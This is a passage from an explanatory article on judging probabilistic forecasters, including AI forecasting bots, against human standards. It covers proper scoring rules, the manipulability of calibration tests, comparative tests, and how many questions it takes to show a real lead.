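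Two strictly proper scores can also rank the same forecasters differently. All such scores place E above D and D above C, because D divides up C's groups, and E divides up D's, without losing any information. But a fifth forecaster, G, might say 0% on 120 days, all of them dry, and 50% on the other 180, half of them wet. G is also perfectly calibrated. D has the better Brier score, 0.13 against 0.15, but G has a slightly better log score, −0.416 against −0.420. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives a similar example with two other forecasters and a different pair of scores. The choice between D and G depends on what the forecasts are for, since G is sure about 120 dry days and D gives a good idea of which days will be wet.

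### The floor set by chance

Even a perfect forecaster can't expect a Brier score of zero on uncertain events. If *q* = *p*, the squared distance is zero but *p*(1 − *p*) remains. The lowest expected score is therefore 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.21 at 30%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%.

The floor limits how large a superhuman forecaster's lead can look. The expected lead over a human standard can't be more than the human standard's average squared distance from *p*. If the best human forecasts are typically 10 percentage points off, a perfect forecaster leads by 0.01, and if they are 5 points off, by 0.0025. On questions with even chances, humans who are 5 points off have an expected score of 0.2525, compared with 0.25 for a perfect forecaster. A reader who saw those two numbers would probably conclude that the forecasters were equally good.

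Small differences in score can therefore reflect useful differences in skill. In the rain example, suppose nobody could know more about the weather than E does. Then 0.11 is the best possible score, and D's 0.13 is only 0.02 away from it. Measuring D against a perfect score of 0 would make the room for improvement look more than six times as large as it is.

Nobody knows the floor for elections or wars. It also falls as better information becomes available, down to zero for a forecaster who knows every outcome. The judge can't work out the floor from the forecaster's own probabilities without already trusting them. If F's probabilities were right, F's expected Brier score would be 0.09, lower than E's 0.11, but F actually scores 0.143. For this reason, Foster and Vohra (2011) conclude in *Calibration* that proper scores can compare two forecasters but can't certify one alone.

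Since the floor varies between questions, a judge should compare scores only on the same questions. A forecaster who knows only the base rate will get 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. This is far better than E's 0.11, but only because the questions are easier. Some meteorologists try to adjust for difficulty by reporting the share of a reference forecast's error that a forecaster removes. If C is the reference, D removes 38% of the error and E removes 48%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. The later section on ForecastBench covers another way to adjust for difficulty.

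### Rare events

The Brier and log scores differ most over events that are very unlikely. In this table, one forecaster gives the right probability and a rival does not:

| Right probability | Rival's forecast | Expected Brier lead | Expected log lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.026 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |

The lead in the first row is about 120 times as large as the lead in the second by Brier score, and only about four times as large by log score. The rival's forecast in the second row is wrong by less than one percentage point, but an insurer who relied on it would expect ten times as many claims as it should.

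The Brier score can also favour a forecaster who ignores a risk over one who overstates it. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than one of 25%, because it is 10 percentage points from the true chance instead of 15. *The problem with the Brier score* uses this example to argue that the Brier score can't be trusted to choose between two forecasts. That goes too far for ordinary questions, but the objection is serious when forecasts are meant to warn people. Serafini and colleagues consider a probability of 0.1%, close to an estimate seismologists made for the area around L'Aquila in Italy shortly before its destructive earthquake. At that probability, a forecaster who says 0% has a better expected Brier score than anyone who says more than 0.2%.

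An average Brier score can hide good forecasts of rare events when it also includes events with more even odds. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions on events with a 50% chance and 50 on events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others, and gets an overall Brier score of 0.125. A second has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves the Brier score on the 50% events from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets about 0.10 overall. The second forecaster has the better score, although a government worried about disasters would prefer the first.

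The Brier score and the log score differ in how they weight decisions that depend on a probability passing some threshold. A town might evacuate if the chance of a flood is above 1%, while a company might launch a product if the chance of success is above 50%. Gneiting and Raftery describe how a proper score can be written as a weighted average over all such thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The log score gives a threshold *t* a weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so the town's decision counts about 25 times as much as the company's. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also finds the log score better suited to rare events because it is more sensitive to probabilities near 0 and 1.

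The choice of score matters when forecasters disagree about catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of various disasters a 0.38% chance and another gives each 3%, the same gap as between the superforecasters and the domain experts on extinction from AI. If 3% is right, the second forecaster's expected lead per question is 0.0007 on the Brier score, which a judge could easily miss among ordinary questions. On the log score it is 0.036, which is more than the expected lead from saying 80% rather than 70% when 80% is right.

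### When one mistake decides the score

The log score's sensitivity means that a single forecast can ruin a forecaster's whole score. As a forecast for something that happens gets closer to 0%, its log score falls without limit, and at exactly 0% the score is minus infinity. Suppose that rain falls on one of the 100 days when E said 0%. E's Brier score rises only from 0.110 to about 0.113, but E's log score becomes minus infinity, and no number of good forecasts can raise it. C would then beat E on the log score even though C never distinguished one day from another.

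Bots that mistake open questions for resolved ones can receive very large penalties in this way. A judge may want the score to reflect this mistake, since someone relying on the bot could lose a lot of money. But if one misread question outweighs hundreds of others, the average is a poor measure of how well the bot usually forecasts.

Some testers therefore limit the penalty. Ye and colleagues note that the log score is no longer strictly proper if a tester sets a minimum for the probability given to the actual outcome. Suppose the tester treats any probability below 1% as 1%, but only if the event happens. A forecaster who believes the chance is 2% now does better by saying 0%, because going below 1% still improves the score if the event doesn't happen but no longer increases the penalty if it does. The tester can remove this incentive by raising every forecast below 1% to 1% before scoring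 it, whether or not the event happens. But 0.1% and 1% then get the same score, which removes much of the reason for using the log score.

Errors in the recorded answers also distort scores. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when software that searches the web decides how questions resolved. If 2% of answers are wrong in either direction, an event with a 0.1% chance will be recorded as happening about 2.1% of the time. A forecaster who says 2.1% then has an expected log score 0.044 better than one who correctly says 0.1%, which is more than six times the advantage of saying 0.1% instead of 1% in the earlier table. The wrong forecast also has a better expected Brier score, by 0.0004. A judge testing forecasts of rare events should therefore check the answers by hand, particularly for events recorded as having happened.

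Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. If an AI system beats the human standard on both scores, the result probably does not depend on which one is used. If it leads on the Brier score but trails on the log score, the judge should look first for events that happened after the system had almost ruled them out. If it leads only on the log score, the human forecasters may have made that kind of mistake, or the system may be better at judging small risks. The judge should choose the main score before the questions resolve, so that the system's makers cannot pick whichever score it won.

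## Testing a forecaster alone and testing two against each other

Proper scores can't certify that a single forecaster is giving the right probabilities. A test that could would be very useful, because a judge would then not need a human standard at all. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the search for such a test, which began with the surprising finding that a forecaster who knows how the test works, but nothing about the events, can often pass.

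Researchers usually describe the problem as a game. A tester first announces a test. Then, each day, a forecaster who knows the weather so far gives the chance of rain. The forecaster may be a true expert, who knows the right probability for every day, or may know no meteorology and only want to pass. The tester wants to pass true experts and fail ignorant forecasters, but knows nothing about the weather that would help tell them apart.

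### Passing a calibration test without any knowledge

Dawid proposed calibration as a test in 1982 and proved that a true expert will pass it in the long run. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can also pass it on every possible sequence of wet and dry days by choosing forecasts at random.

In one simple strategy of this kind, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a running error for each, which is the number of wet days that followed that forecast minus the number it implied. If 23 of the 50 days given 40% were wet, the error for 40% is +3, because the forecast implied 20. The error for 0% can never be negative and the error for 100% can never be positive, so there is always either a forecast with no error or a pair of neighbouring forecasts where the lower has had too many wet days and the higher too few. The forecaster uses a forecast with no error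 if there is one, and otherwise picks one of the pair at random.

Suppose the error is +3 for forecasts of 40% and −3 for forecasts of 50%, and the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between them. If it rains, the error gets worse by 0.6 if the coin chose 40%, and better by 0.5 if it chose 50%. If it stays dry, the error gets better by 0.4 if the coin chose 40%, and worse by 0.5 if it chose 50%. Whatever the weather, the error gets worse by only 0.05 on average. When the two errors differ in size, the forecaster uses a weighted coin. Over a long record, the errors stay small compared with the number of days, and steps finer than 10% make them even smaller.

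The forecaster needs the coin because, if it followed a fixed rule, somebody who knew the rule and controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Nobody can do this when the next forecast depends on a coin that the forecaster has not yet tossed.

If past weather gives no clue to tomorrow's, a forecaster using this strategy will be no help in choosing a picnic day, because the forecasts will separate wet days from dry ones no better than C's 30% every day did in the rain example. A tester might therefore ask for more than calibration. Foster and Vohra consider weather that alternates between dry and wet. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, but a tester who checks odd and even days separately will find the fault. The tester could add checks for days that follow rain, days that follow three dry ones, and so on.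 Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a forecaster who starts with no knowledge of the weather can eventually satisfy, at once, every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out. On alternating weather, such a forecaster would have to learn the pattern along the way.

### Why other tests have the same weakness

Suppose a tester sets a one-day test of rain forecasting and accepts a 5% risk of failing a true expert. If the forecaster says the chance of rain is 50%, the tester has to pass them whether or not it rains, because failing them after either outcome would mean failing a true expert half the time. An ignorant forecaster can therefore be sure of passing by saying 50%.

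A longer record seems to give the tester more to work with. But Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can still pass if three conditions hold:

- The tester reaches a verdict after a finite number of days.
- The verdict depends only on the outcomes and the forecasts actually made.
- A true expert passes with some high probability, such as 95%, whatever process produces the weather.

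For any such test, some randomised strategy passes with at least the same probability on every sequence of weather.

The proof relies on the minimax theorem, a result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A forecaster who knew what process, possibly a random one, produced the weather could pass by reporting the probabilities that follow from it, because the test has to pass true experts. The minimax theorem implies that if a player has a good reply to every strategy an opponent could announce, the player also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them. The forecaster can use that strategy to pass without knowing the process. Keeping the test secret may not help. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and such a mixture also passes true experts.

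Later theorems cover more powerful tests. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), the tester can demand a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history of weather. An ignorant forecaster can still avoid failing for any number of days they choose beforehand. This remains true if the tester knows that the weather comes from a limited set of processes, as long as the set is convex (it includes every random mixture of its members) and compact (a technical condition that, roughly, makes the set include its own limits).

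Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, shows that even with a record that never ends, an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that a true expert always passes. This holds if the test uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, and is "Borel", a mathematical condition that ordinary tests meet. Under the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, there are non-Borel tests that nobody can cheat, but they are of no practical use.

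### Ways round the impossibility

Some tests escape these results by using forecasts for weather that never happened. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one that true experts pass with probability one. No matter how an ignorant forecaster randomises, they are certain to fail on some sequences of weather. A tester could get the necessary forecasts more easily from an AI system than from a person, by running it on invented histories. But the 2008 theorem still applies, so an ignorant forecaster can delay failing beyond any deadline the tester sets.

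Using knowledge about the process is more practical. In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) works out when such knowledge is enough for reliable testing. The tester invents a rival forecaster who starts with beliefs spread over all the permitted processes and updates them by Bayes' rule. A real forecaster has to choose one of the permitted processes, and passes if that process gives the whole record a higher probability than the rival does. Reliable testing is possible if, for some choice of starting beliefs, the rival's predictions are far enough from those of every permitted process, as measured by the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any event. Pomatto also proves that, for a given length of record and risk of failing true experts, the best test of this kind is at least as hard to cheat as any other test.

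Suppose the tester knows that rain has the same chance every day, independently of other days, but doesn't know what that chance is. The invented rival starts by treating every chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If it then rains on 10 of 100 days, a forecaster who said 10% throughout gave that record about 13 times the probability that the rival did. Any whole-number forecast from 5% to 18%, repeated every day, would also pass. An ignorant forecaster has to pick a number before the first day, and no way of randomising can ensure that it falls in that range.

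Without such a restriction, beating a known rival proves very little. Pomatto gives a simple method for beating one. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry. The forecaster copies the rival's probabilities, picks one sequence at random, and spreads all of that sequence's probability over the other 1,023. The forecaster now gives each of those a slightly higher probability than the rival does, so the forecaster passes unless the chosen sequence occurs, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024.

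*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) restricts the process in another way, to the kinds that statisticians normally use, where a forecaster eventually learns enough from the data to make a sharp prediction of future frequencies. The test requires forecasters to name a date by which they will be able to make that prediction. Such restrictions may be reasonable for rain or machine failures, but nobody knows enough about wars and elections to say which processes to permit.

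The tester can also use a test that fails some true experts. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, Stewart (2009) gives the tester prior beliefs and a likelihood test, which compares how probable the record was under different forecasts. The test fails true experts when the tester would quickly learn the right probabilities without them. This matters little if the tester only wants to know whether to hire the expert.

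Another approach is to make cheating require too much computation. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Fortnow and Vohra that treats the sequence of outcomes as a number followed by a list of its possible factors. When the list is correct, the test fails any forecaster who did not give such sequences a high probability. An ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which cryptographers generally assume to be hard. The test is quick to run because multiplying the factors to check them is easy.

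Payments can also help in some cases. In an example from Whitmeyer and Zhang's *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2023), an expert receives 250 for naming which of two outcomes will not happen, and pays a fine of 600 if it does. An ignorant expert who tosses a coin expects to lose 50. An informed expert who thinks the outcomes equally likely can pay 50 for a clue that is right three times in four. Using the clue reduces the expected fine to 150 and leaves an expected profit of 50. Only the informed expert accepts the contract, but the method depends on whether informed experts can learn more at a reasonable cost.

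### Why a second forecaster changes the result

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if a tester knows one of two forecasters is a true expert, a simple test can identify which one. For each forecaster, the tester multiplies the probabilities they gave to what happened, then chooses the forecaster with the larger product. This is the same as choosing the forecaster with the better total log score.

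An ignorant forecaster can't reliably win this contest against a true expert. Suppose that on some day the expert gives rain its right probability, *p*, and the rival says *q*. Dividing the rival's probability for the outcome by the expert's gives *q*/*p* if it rains and (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The expected value of this ratio is

*p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

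The expected value of the running product of these ratios therefore never grows, whatever *q* is and however the rival chose it. Since the product starts at 1 and never becomes negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So if the tester waits for one forecaster to lead by a factor of 20, the risk of choosing the wrong one is at most 5%. When the two disagree, the logarithm of the product falls on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section, so the expert tends to pull ahead.

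Al-Najjar and Weinstein's guarantee is stronger than this. The tester chooses how reliable the test must be and how close two forecasts must be to count as close. These choices determine a number of days, *K*, that doesn't depend on the weather or the rival's strategy. With the chosen reliability, either the test picks the true expert or the rival's forecasts were close to the expert's on all but *K* days.

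The minimax argument no longer works because the expert knows something that the ignorant forecaster can't report. Suppose a hidden coin toss each morning sets the chance of rain at either 90% or 10%. A forecaster who always says 50% gives the right probability for someone who can't see the coin, so there are no grounds for failing them when they are tested alone. But a rival who sees the coin will say 90% or 10%. If the outcome the rival thought more likely happens on nine of ten days, the record is about 40 times as probable under the rival's forecasts as under the constant 50%.

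Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, ask what a fair comparison should look like, and give the tester a confidence level instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Their test multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened. If the product is *f* for the first forecaster and *g* for the second, their ranks are *f*/(*f* + *g*) and *g*/(*f* + *g*). In the opening case, the forecaster's rank is 56% or 25%, the same as under Bayes' rule.

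Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that this is essentially the only test with three properties:

- **Anonymity:** only the forecasts and outcomes count, not who made the forecasts.
- **Freedom from error:** by each forecaster's own probabilities, the test is unlikely to end up strongly preferring the other. The chance of finishing with a rank below 10%, for example, is at most one in nine.
- **Reasonableness:** if some outcome is sufficiently more likely according to one forecaster than the other, that forecaster has some chance of ranking higher when it occurs.

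Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test lacks the second property, because it picks a winner however small the lead. Suppose a true expert gives a 90% chance of rain on the first day, a rival gives 100%, and they make identical forecasts from then on. If it rains on the first day, the test will rank the rival higher forever. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's test gives the rival a rank of 53%, which better reflects such weak evidence.

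### Cross-calibration

Likelihood tests show which forecaster is ahead but not where the other's forecasts were off. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test that finds these errors by checking each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. If one forecaster repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise in periods when another gives 30%, at least one of them must fail the test, because unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods.

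In the rain example, D and E were both perfectly calibrated, and E split each of D's two groups of days into two. Cross-calibration sorts the same 300 days by both forecasts:

| D's forecast | E's forecast | Days | Wet days | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 70% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 10% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 0% |

E's forecast matches the frequency in every row, and D's matches it in none. On the days when D said 70%, it rained 90% of the time when E said 90% and 50% of the time when E said 50%. This shows that E knew more about those days, although D's forecasts show no fault when tested alone. The likelihood test also favours E, because the whole record is more than 80 billion times as probable under E's forecasts as under D's.

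A true expert passes Feinberg and Stewart's test with probability one, whatever the other forecasters do. When a true expert is present, an ignorant forecaster fails except on a set of weather processes that is small in a topological sense. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) cautions that failure on a topologically large set of processes does not give the odds of catching an ignorant forecaster. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Feinberg and Stewart can't give a time limit that holds for all processes.

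Two forecasters can both fail cross-calibration because each has information the other lacks. Suppose H and J each forecast either a 70% or a 30% chance of rain, and each of the four combinations occurs on 100 days. It rains on 90 of the 100 days when both say 70%, on 50 of the 100 days for each combination where they disagree, and on 10 of the 100 days when both say 30%. Each is perfectly calibrated alone, and their scores are equal. But when both say 70%, it rains 90% of the time, so both fail cross-calibration, and someone who combined their forecasts would score better than either. An AI system and a team of human forecasters could easily be in this position if the system has processed more text and the team has better judgement about what matters.

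### When neither forecaster knows the truth

In a real tournament, no contestant is a true expert, so the guarantees about identifying one don't apply, but a comparison can still favour the less inaccurate forecaster. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine that the chance of rain is always 50%, and that one forecaster always predicts 60% and another 10%. After ten days, five of them rainy, their test gives the first a rank of more than 99%, although both are wrong. *Manipulability of comparative tests*, by Olszewski and Sandroni, considers tests that try to certify the contestants as well as rank them. It proves that if such a test must be unlikely to reject the right probabilities, several ignorant forecasters can all pass it without coordinating.

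This matters less for a claim that a forecaster is superhuman, because a superhuman forecaster need not know the truth. The judge can assume that the human forecasts are right and check whether the outcomes make this hard to believe. By the argument about ratios, if the human forecasts were right, no strategy would have more than a 5% chance of ever leading them by a factor of 20. Pomatto's trick of ruling out one sequence gains a factor of only about 1.001. A forecaster that knew the truth would not get a large lead over humans who also knew it, but it would not be superhuman either.

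A large lead may come from correcting the human forecasts rather than from knowing more about the world. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can beat others by working from their forecasts, just as a judge could correct F's overconfidence in the rain example without looking at the sky. Such corrections are useful, but they don't show whether an AI system can outpredict people without their help. To test that, the judge should collect both sets of forecasts before either side sees the other's.

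The order also matters when the contestants make decisions. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a government and an opposition that recommend actions, where the public sees only the results of what the government did. Neither has to know the truth, but one has all the other's information and more. A test based on average scores can identify the better-informed side in the long run if they choose at the same time, but no such test works in general if one responds to the other. Even when they choose at the same time, the test can encourage bad decisions. With two options, no test of this kind can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the best achievable welfare, and a coin toss already guarantees half.

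Multiplying probabilities also needs more care in a tournament than in the theory. In the theory, forecasters see each day's weather before forecasting the next day's, so the product of a forecaster's probabilities is the probability it gave to the whole record, even if the days are related. In a tournament, hundreds of questions may be open at once. If one surprise settles 20 of them, it affects the product 20 times, and a 20-fold lead no longer limits the risk of error to 5%.

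Cross-calibration needs many questions. If two forecasters use steps of ten percentage points, there are 121 possible pairs of forecasts, and a tournament with 350 questions has fewer than three questions per pair on average. A judge with few questions can combine the pairs into broader groups, chosen before the outcomes are known. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2017) provides statistical tests and diagnostic tools for the method.

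The judge in the opening case would learn most from grouping all the questions to which the judge gave about 70% and the forecaster about 90%. If around 90% of those events happen, the forecaster's seemingly overconfident forecasts were right as a group. If 82% happen, both were wrong but the forecaster was closer. At 81%, the Brier score favours the forecaster and the log score favours the judge, so the choice of score can decide a close contest when neither has the right probabilities.

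These comparisons work best when the judge picks the two contestants in advance. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, explains that the more accurate of two forecasters will probably score better, but in the paper's simulations of large tournaments, the winner is unlikely to be among the most accurate. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, attribute this kind of weakness in the standard design to noisy outcomes. They find that the design neither rewards honest forecasts nor uses the data efficiently. An AI company that enters 50 versions of a system and reports the best result therefore gives much weaker evidence of accuracy than one that names a single version beforehand.

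## How many questions it takes to show a lead

Luck can decide a contest even between two forecasters whom the judge chose in advance. The judge therefore needs to know how many questions it takes to tell a real lead from a lucky one.

Suppose the right probability of an event is 80%. One forecaster says 80% and a rival says 70%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.09, so the better forecaster gains 0.05. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.64 and 0.49, and the better forecaster loses 0.15. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01 per question. The standard deviation, which measures how much the gain varies from one question to the next, is 0.08, or eight times the average.

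If one forecaster gives the right probability *p* and the rival is off by *d*, the average Brier lead is *d*². The lead on a single question takes one of two values, depending on the outcome. These values are 2*d* apart, so the standard deviation of the lead is 2*d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Averaging over *n* independent questions leaves the expected lead at *d*² but divides the standard deviation by √*n*. Statisticians call the result the standard error. A conventional two-sided test at the 5% level declares a winner if the lead is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when the forecasters are equally good. For the better forecaster to have an 80% chance of passing, the expected lead has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

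*d*² = 2.8 × 2*d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) / √*n*

Solving for *n* gives about 31*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² questions:

| Right probability | Rival off by 10 points | Rival off by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 780 | 3,100 |
| 80% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 95% | 150 | 600 |

Halving the rival's error quadruples the number of questions needed to show a lead. With only 100 questions, the forecaster who says 80% would pass the test about a quarter of the time, and the one who says 70% would finish ahead about 9% of the time.

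The judge doesn't know *p*, but *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than a quarter, so the standard deviation of the lead on one question is never more than the distance between the two forecasts. MacKay (2025) derives a rule of thumb from this in *Who has the best probabilities?* If two forecasters typically differ by 10 points on 100 questions, the standard error of the lead is below 0.01, and the judge should look for a lead of more than 0.02. A perfect forecaster could expect a lead of only half that over a rival who is 10 points off.

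These numbers assume that both forecasters answer the same questions. If each answered a different set, the judge could not subtract their scores question by question, so luck with the outcomes would no longer largely cancel. In the 80% example, each forecaster would need about 6,500 questions instead of 500, even if the two sets were equally difficult.

Switching to the log score makes little difference on ordinary questions, where it raises the number needed from 500 to about 550, but it helps with rare events. If the right probability for each of various disasters is 3% and a rival forecasts 0.38%, the judge needs about 1,300 questions with the Brier score and about 770 with the log score.

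### When the better forecaster is also wrong

A superhuman forecaster will usually be wrong too, but by less than the humans are. If *p* is then a distance *m* from the midpoint between the two forecasts, the judge needs about 7.8*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*² questions. This agrees with the earlier formula, because *m* = *d*/2 when one forecaster is exactly right.

Suppose the right probability is 80% and the humans forecast 70%. If an AI system forecasts 75%, the midpoint between the two forecasts is 72.5% and the judge needs about 220 questions. If the system forecasts 85%, it is just as close to the right probability, but the midpoint is 77.5% and the judge needs about 2,000. If the system is 5 points off in a direction unrelated to the human error, the judge needs about 1,100. A system that makes smaller versions of human mistakes is therefore easier to prove superior than an equally accurate one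 that makes different mistakes.

Questions on which the two forecasters agree add almost nothing to the comparison. If the forecasters differ on only a fifth of the questions, the judge needs about five times as many questions as if they differed on all of them. To save effort, the judge can collect forecasts on a large set and follow up only the questions where the two disagree, provided these are selected before the outcomes are known. The result then covers only disputed questions.

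### Related questions

The formula assumes that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the others. If each topic has *k* questions, and a forecaster's leads on any two questions in the same topic have a correlation of *r*, the number of questions must be multiplied by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. With ten questions per topic and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so 500 questions become about 1,400, and 2,000 become about 5,600.

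Adding more questions on the same topic soon helps very little. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, ten questions are worth about 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth about 4.8, and no number is worth more than five. A judge with time for 100 more questions should spread them over new topics.

The amount of evidence a set of questions gives depends on how correlated the leads are, rather than the outcomes. In the 2026 Senate races, Good Judgment gave the Democrats a higher chance than the market did in four states that they then won. If its forecast had been higher than the market's in only two of those states and lower in the others, the same four wins would have helped Good Judgment in two states and hurt it in the other two. If the leads in all 16 races had a correlation of 0.2 with each other, they would give as much evidence as four independent races.

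Nobody can measure these correlations well from one tournament, so Metaculus proposed a set of weights for its 2024 contest between AI bots and professional forecasters. An unrelated question counts as 1. In a group of *N* logically related questions, such as whether a figure will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each question counts as log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Three related questions therefore count as 1.5 in total. A group of 15 would count as 3.75, which is about the total you would get by assuming a correlation of 0.2. Metaculus also gave a repeated question half the weight of the original.

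The weights changed the rankings considerably. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, largely because it had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together now counted as only 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had forecast on more than 100 questions. Metaculus concluded that luck still played a large part even with that many questions. Choosing the weights takes some judgement, so the judge should set them before the questions resolve.

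### Simulated contests

Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (2023) describes a simulation in which the tester knows the right probabilities, unlike in real life. Each of its 1,000 runs drew 1,000 probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then used each one to draw an outcome. One forecaster always gave the right probability. Four others added random noise to the log odds of that probability, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The same noise moves a forecast of 50% by more percentage points than one of 95%. Metaculus compared each noisy forecaster's log scores with the perfect forecaster's using a paired t-test, a standard test of whether an average difference could be zero.

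In contests of 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much noise won about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test came out significant in fewer than half of the runs.

The method behind the sample-size formula gives almost the same chances of an upset, 9% and 24%. It also shows how many questions each comparison would need for an 80% chance of a significant result:

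| Noise in log odds (standard deviation) | Average error (percentage points) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 19,000 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 790 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 225 |

One reader asked Metaculus whether a difference too small to show up in 100 questions matters. The author replied that a consistent error of ten percentage points does matter, and even that is hard to detect. The reader has a point about the smallest differences. An error of 1.3 points on ordinary questions would change few decisions, and nobody is likely to run a tournament of 19,000 questions to detect an error that small.

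The problem is worse in large tournaments than in these contests between two forecasters. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with 300 contestants. The true probabilities were 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, with ten questions at each. Each contestant's forecasts were off by a fixed amount, from 0 to 30 percentage points, and whether they were too high or too low was random on each question.

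When only two contestants competed, the more accurate one usually won. Someone who was 5 points off beat someone who was 10 points off 77% of the time, and someone who was 15 points off 92% of the time. But when all 300 competed, the winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

This happens because the best contestants give almost identical forecasts and so get almost identical scores. Less accurate contestants differ more from one another. Most score worse, but there are many of them, and a few will happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions.

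Aldous considers 100 events that each have a 50% chance, with forecasters scored by the sum of their squared errors, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If 300 contestants make forecasts that are off by up to 30 percentage points, the winning score will probably be around 23, which a perfect forecaster can't reach.

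The effect is weaker when nobody is close to the truth. In simulations where even the best contestants made substantial errors, better forecasters were more likely to win, but the winners still ranked lower in skill than most people would guess. Aldous also assumes that contestants' errors are unrelated. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together, so fewer of them will score well by luck. The superforecasters' continued accuracy suggests that real tournaments identify skill, but choosing a group of top scorers and testing them again is much safer than trusting one winner's score.

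### Testing many entrants at once

If a judge applies a significance test to every forecaster, some can pass by luck. Metaculus compares this to tossing each of 100 fair coins five times. About three of them will land heads every time, and anyone who looked only at those three would think they were biased.

Suppose 40 AI systems are exactly as good as the human standard. Each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better, so on average one of them will. If their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false success. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 40 systems, the original example then needs about 1,060 questions instead of 500. That is a moderate increase for 40 comparisons, but the judge has to count every system tested, including any that the company chose not to report. The problem is larger for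 the 527 simultaneous tests on ForecastBench, which a later section discusses.

Metaculus chose instead to make only one comparison. It planned to select a team of bots using questions the professionals had not answered, then compare the team's median forecast with the professionals' median on the questions both had answered. Luck in the selection can't carry over to the comparison if the two sets of questions are unrelated.

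In the early results, the bot with the best record against the professionals ranked only 40th among the bots. It had given a 1% chance to an award win that then happened, but the professionals had not forecast that question, so the mistake didn't count in the comparison with them. The 95% confidence interval for the bot's average lead over the professionals ran from −14 to 28 points on Metaculus's scale, so it could easily have been a worse forecaster than they were.

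### Stopping when the result looks good

The 5% risk of error applies only when the judge tests for a lead once, at a time chosen in advance. A judge who checks the scores ten times at equal intervals as questions resolve, and stops as soon as one forecaster's lead is significant, has about a 19% chance of finding such a lead between two equally good forecasters. If the judge keeps checking indefinitely, a false result is almost certain.

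Early results can also be biased. Metaculus gives the example of a ten-year tournament with 100 questions, each about an event with a 20% chance of happening before the deadline. After one year, about two of the events will have happened, and the other questions will still be open because they can't resolve "no" until the deadline. A forecaster who said 50% on everything will therefore be ahead of one who correctly said 20%. Metaculus avoids this by leaving each question out of its analysis until the scheduled date, even if the event happens earlier.

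The easiest way to avoid a misleading early stop is to choose the number of questions and the date of the test beforehand. A judge who wants to keep checking can instead use a confidence sequence, as constructed in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023). This is a series of intervals, one computed after each outcome. With at least 95% probability, every interval contains the true average lead up to that point. The judge can therefore check the interval after each outcome and stop once it excludes zero.

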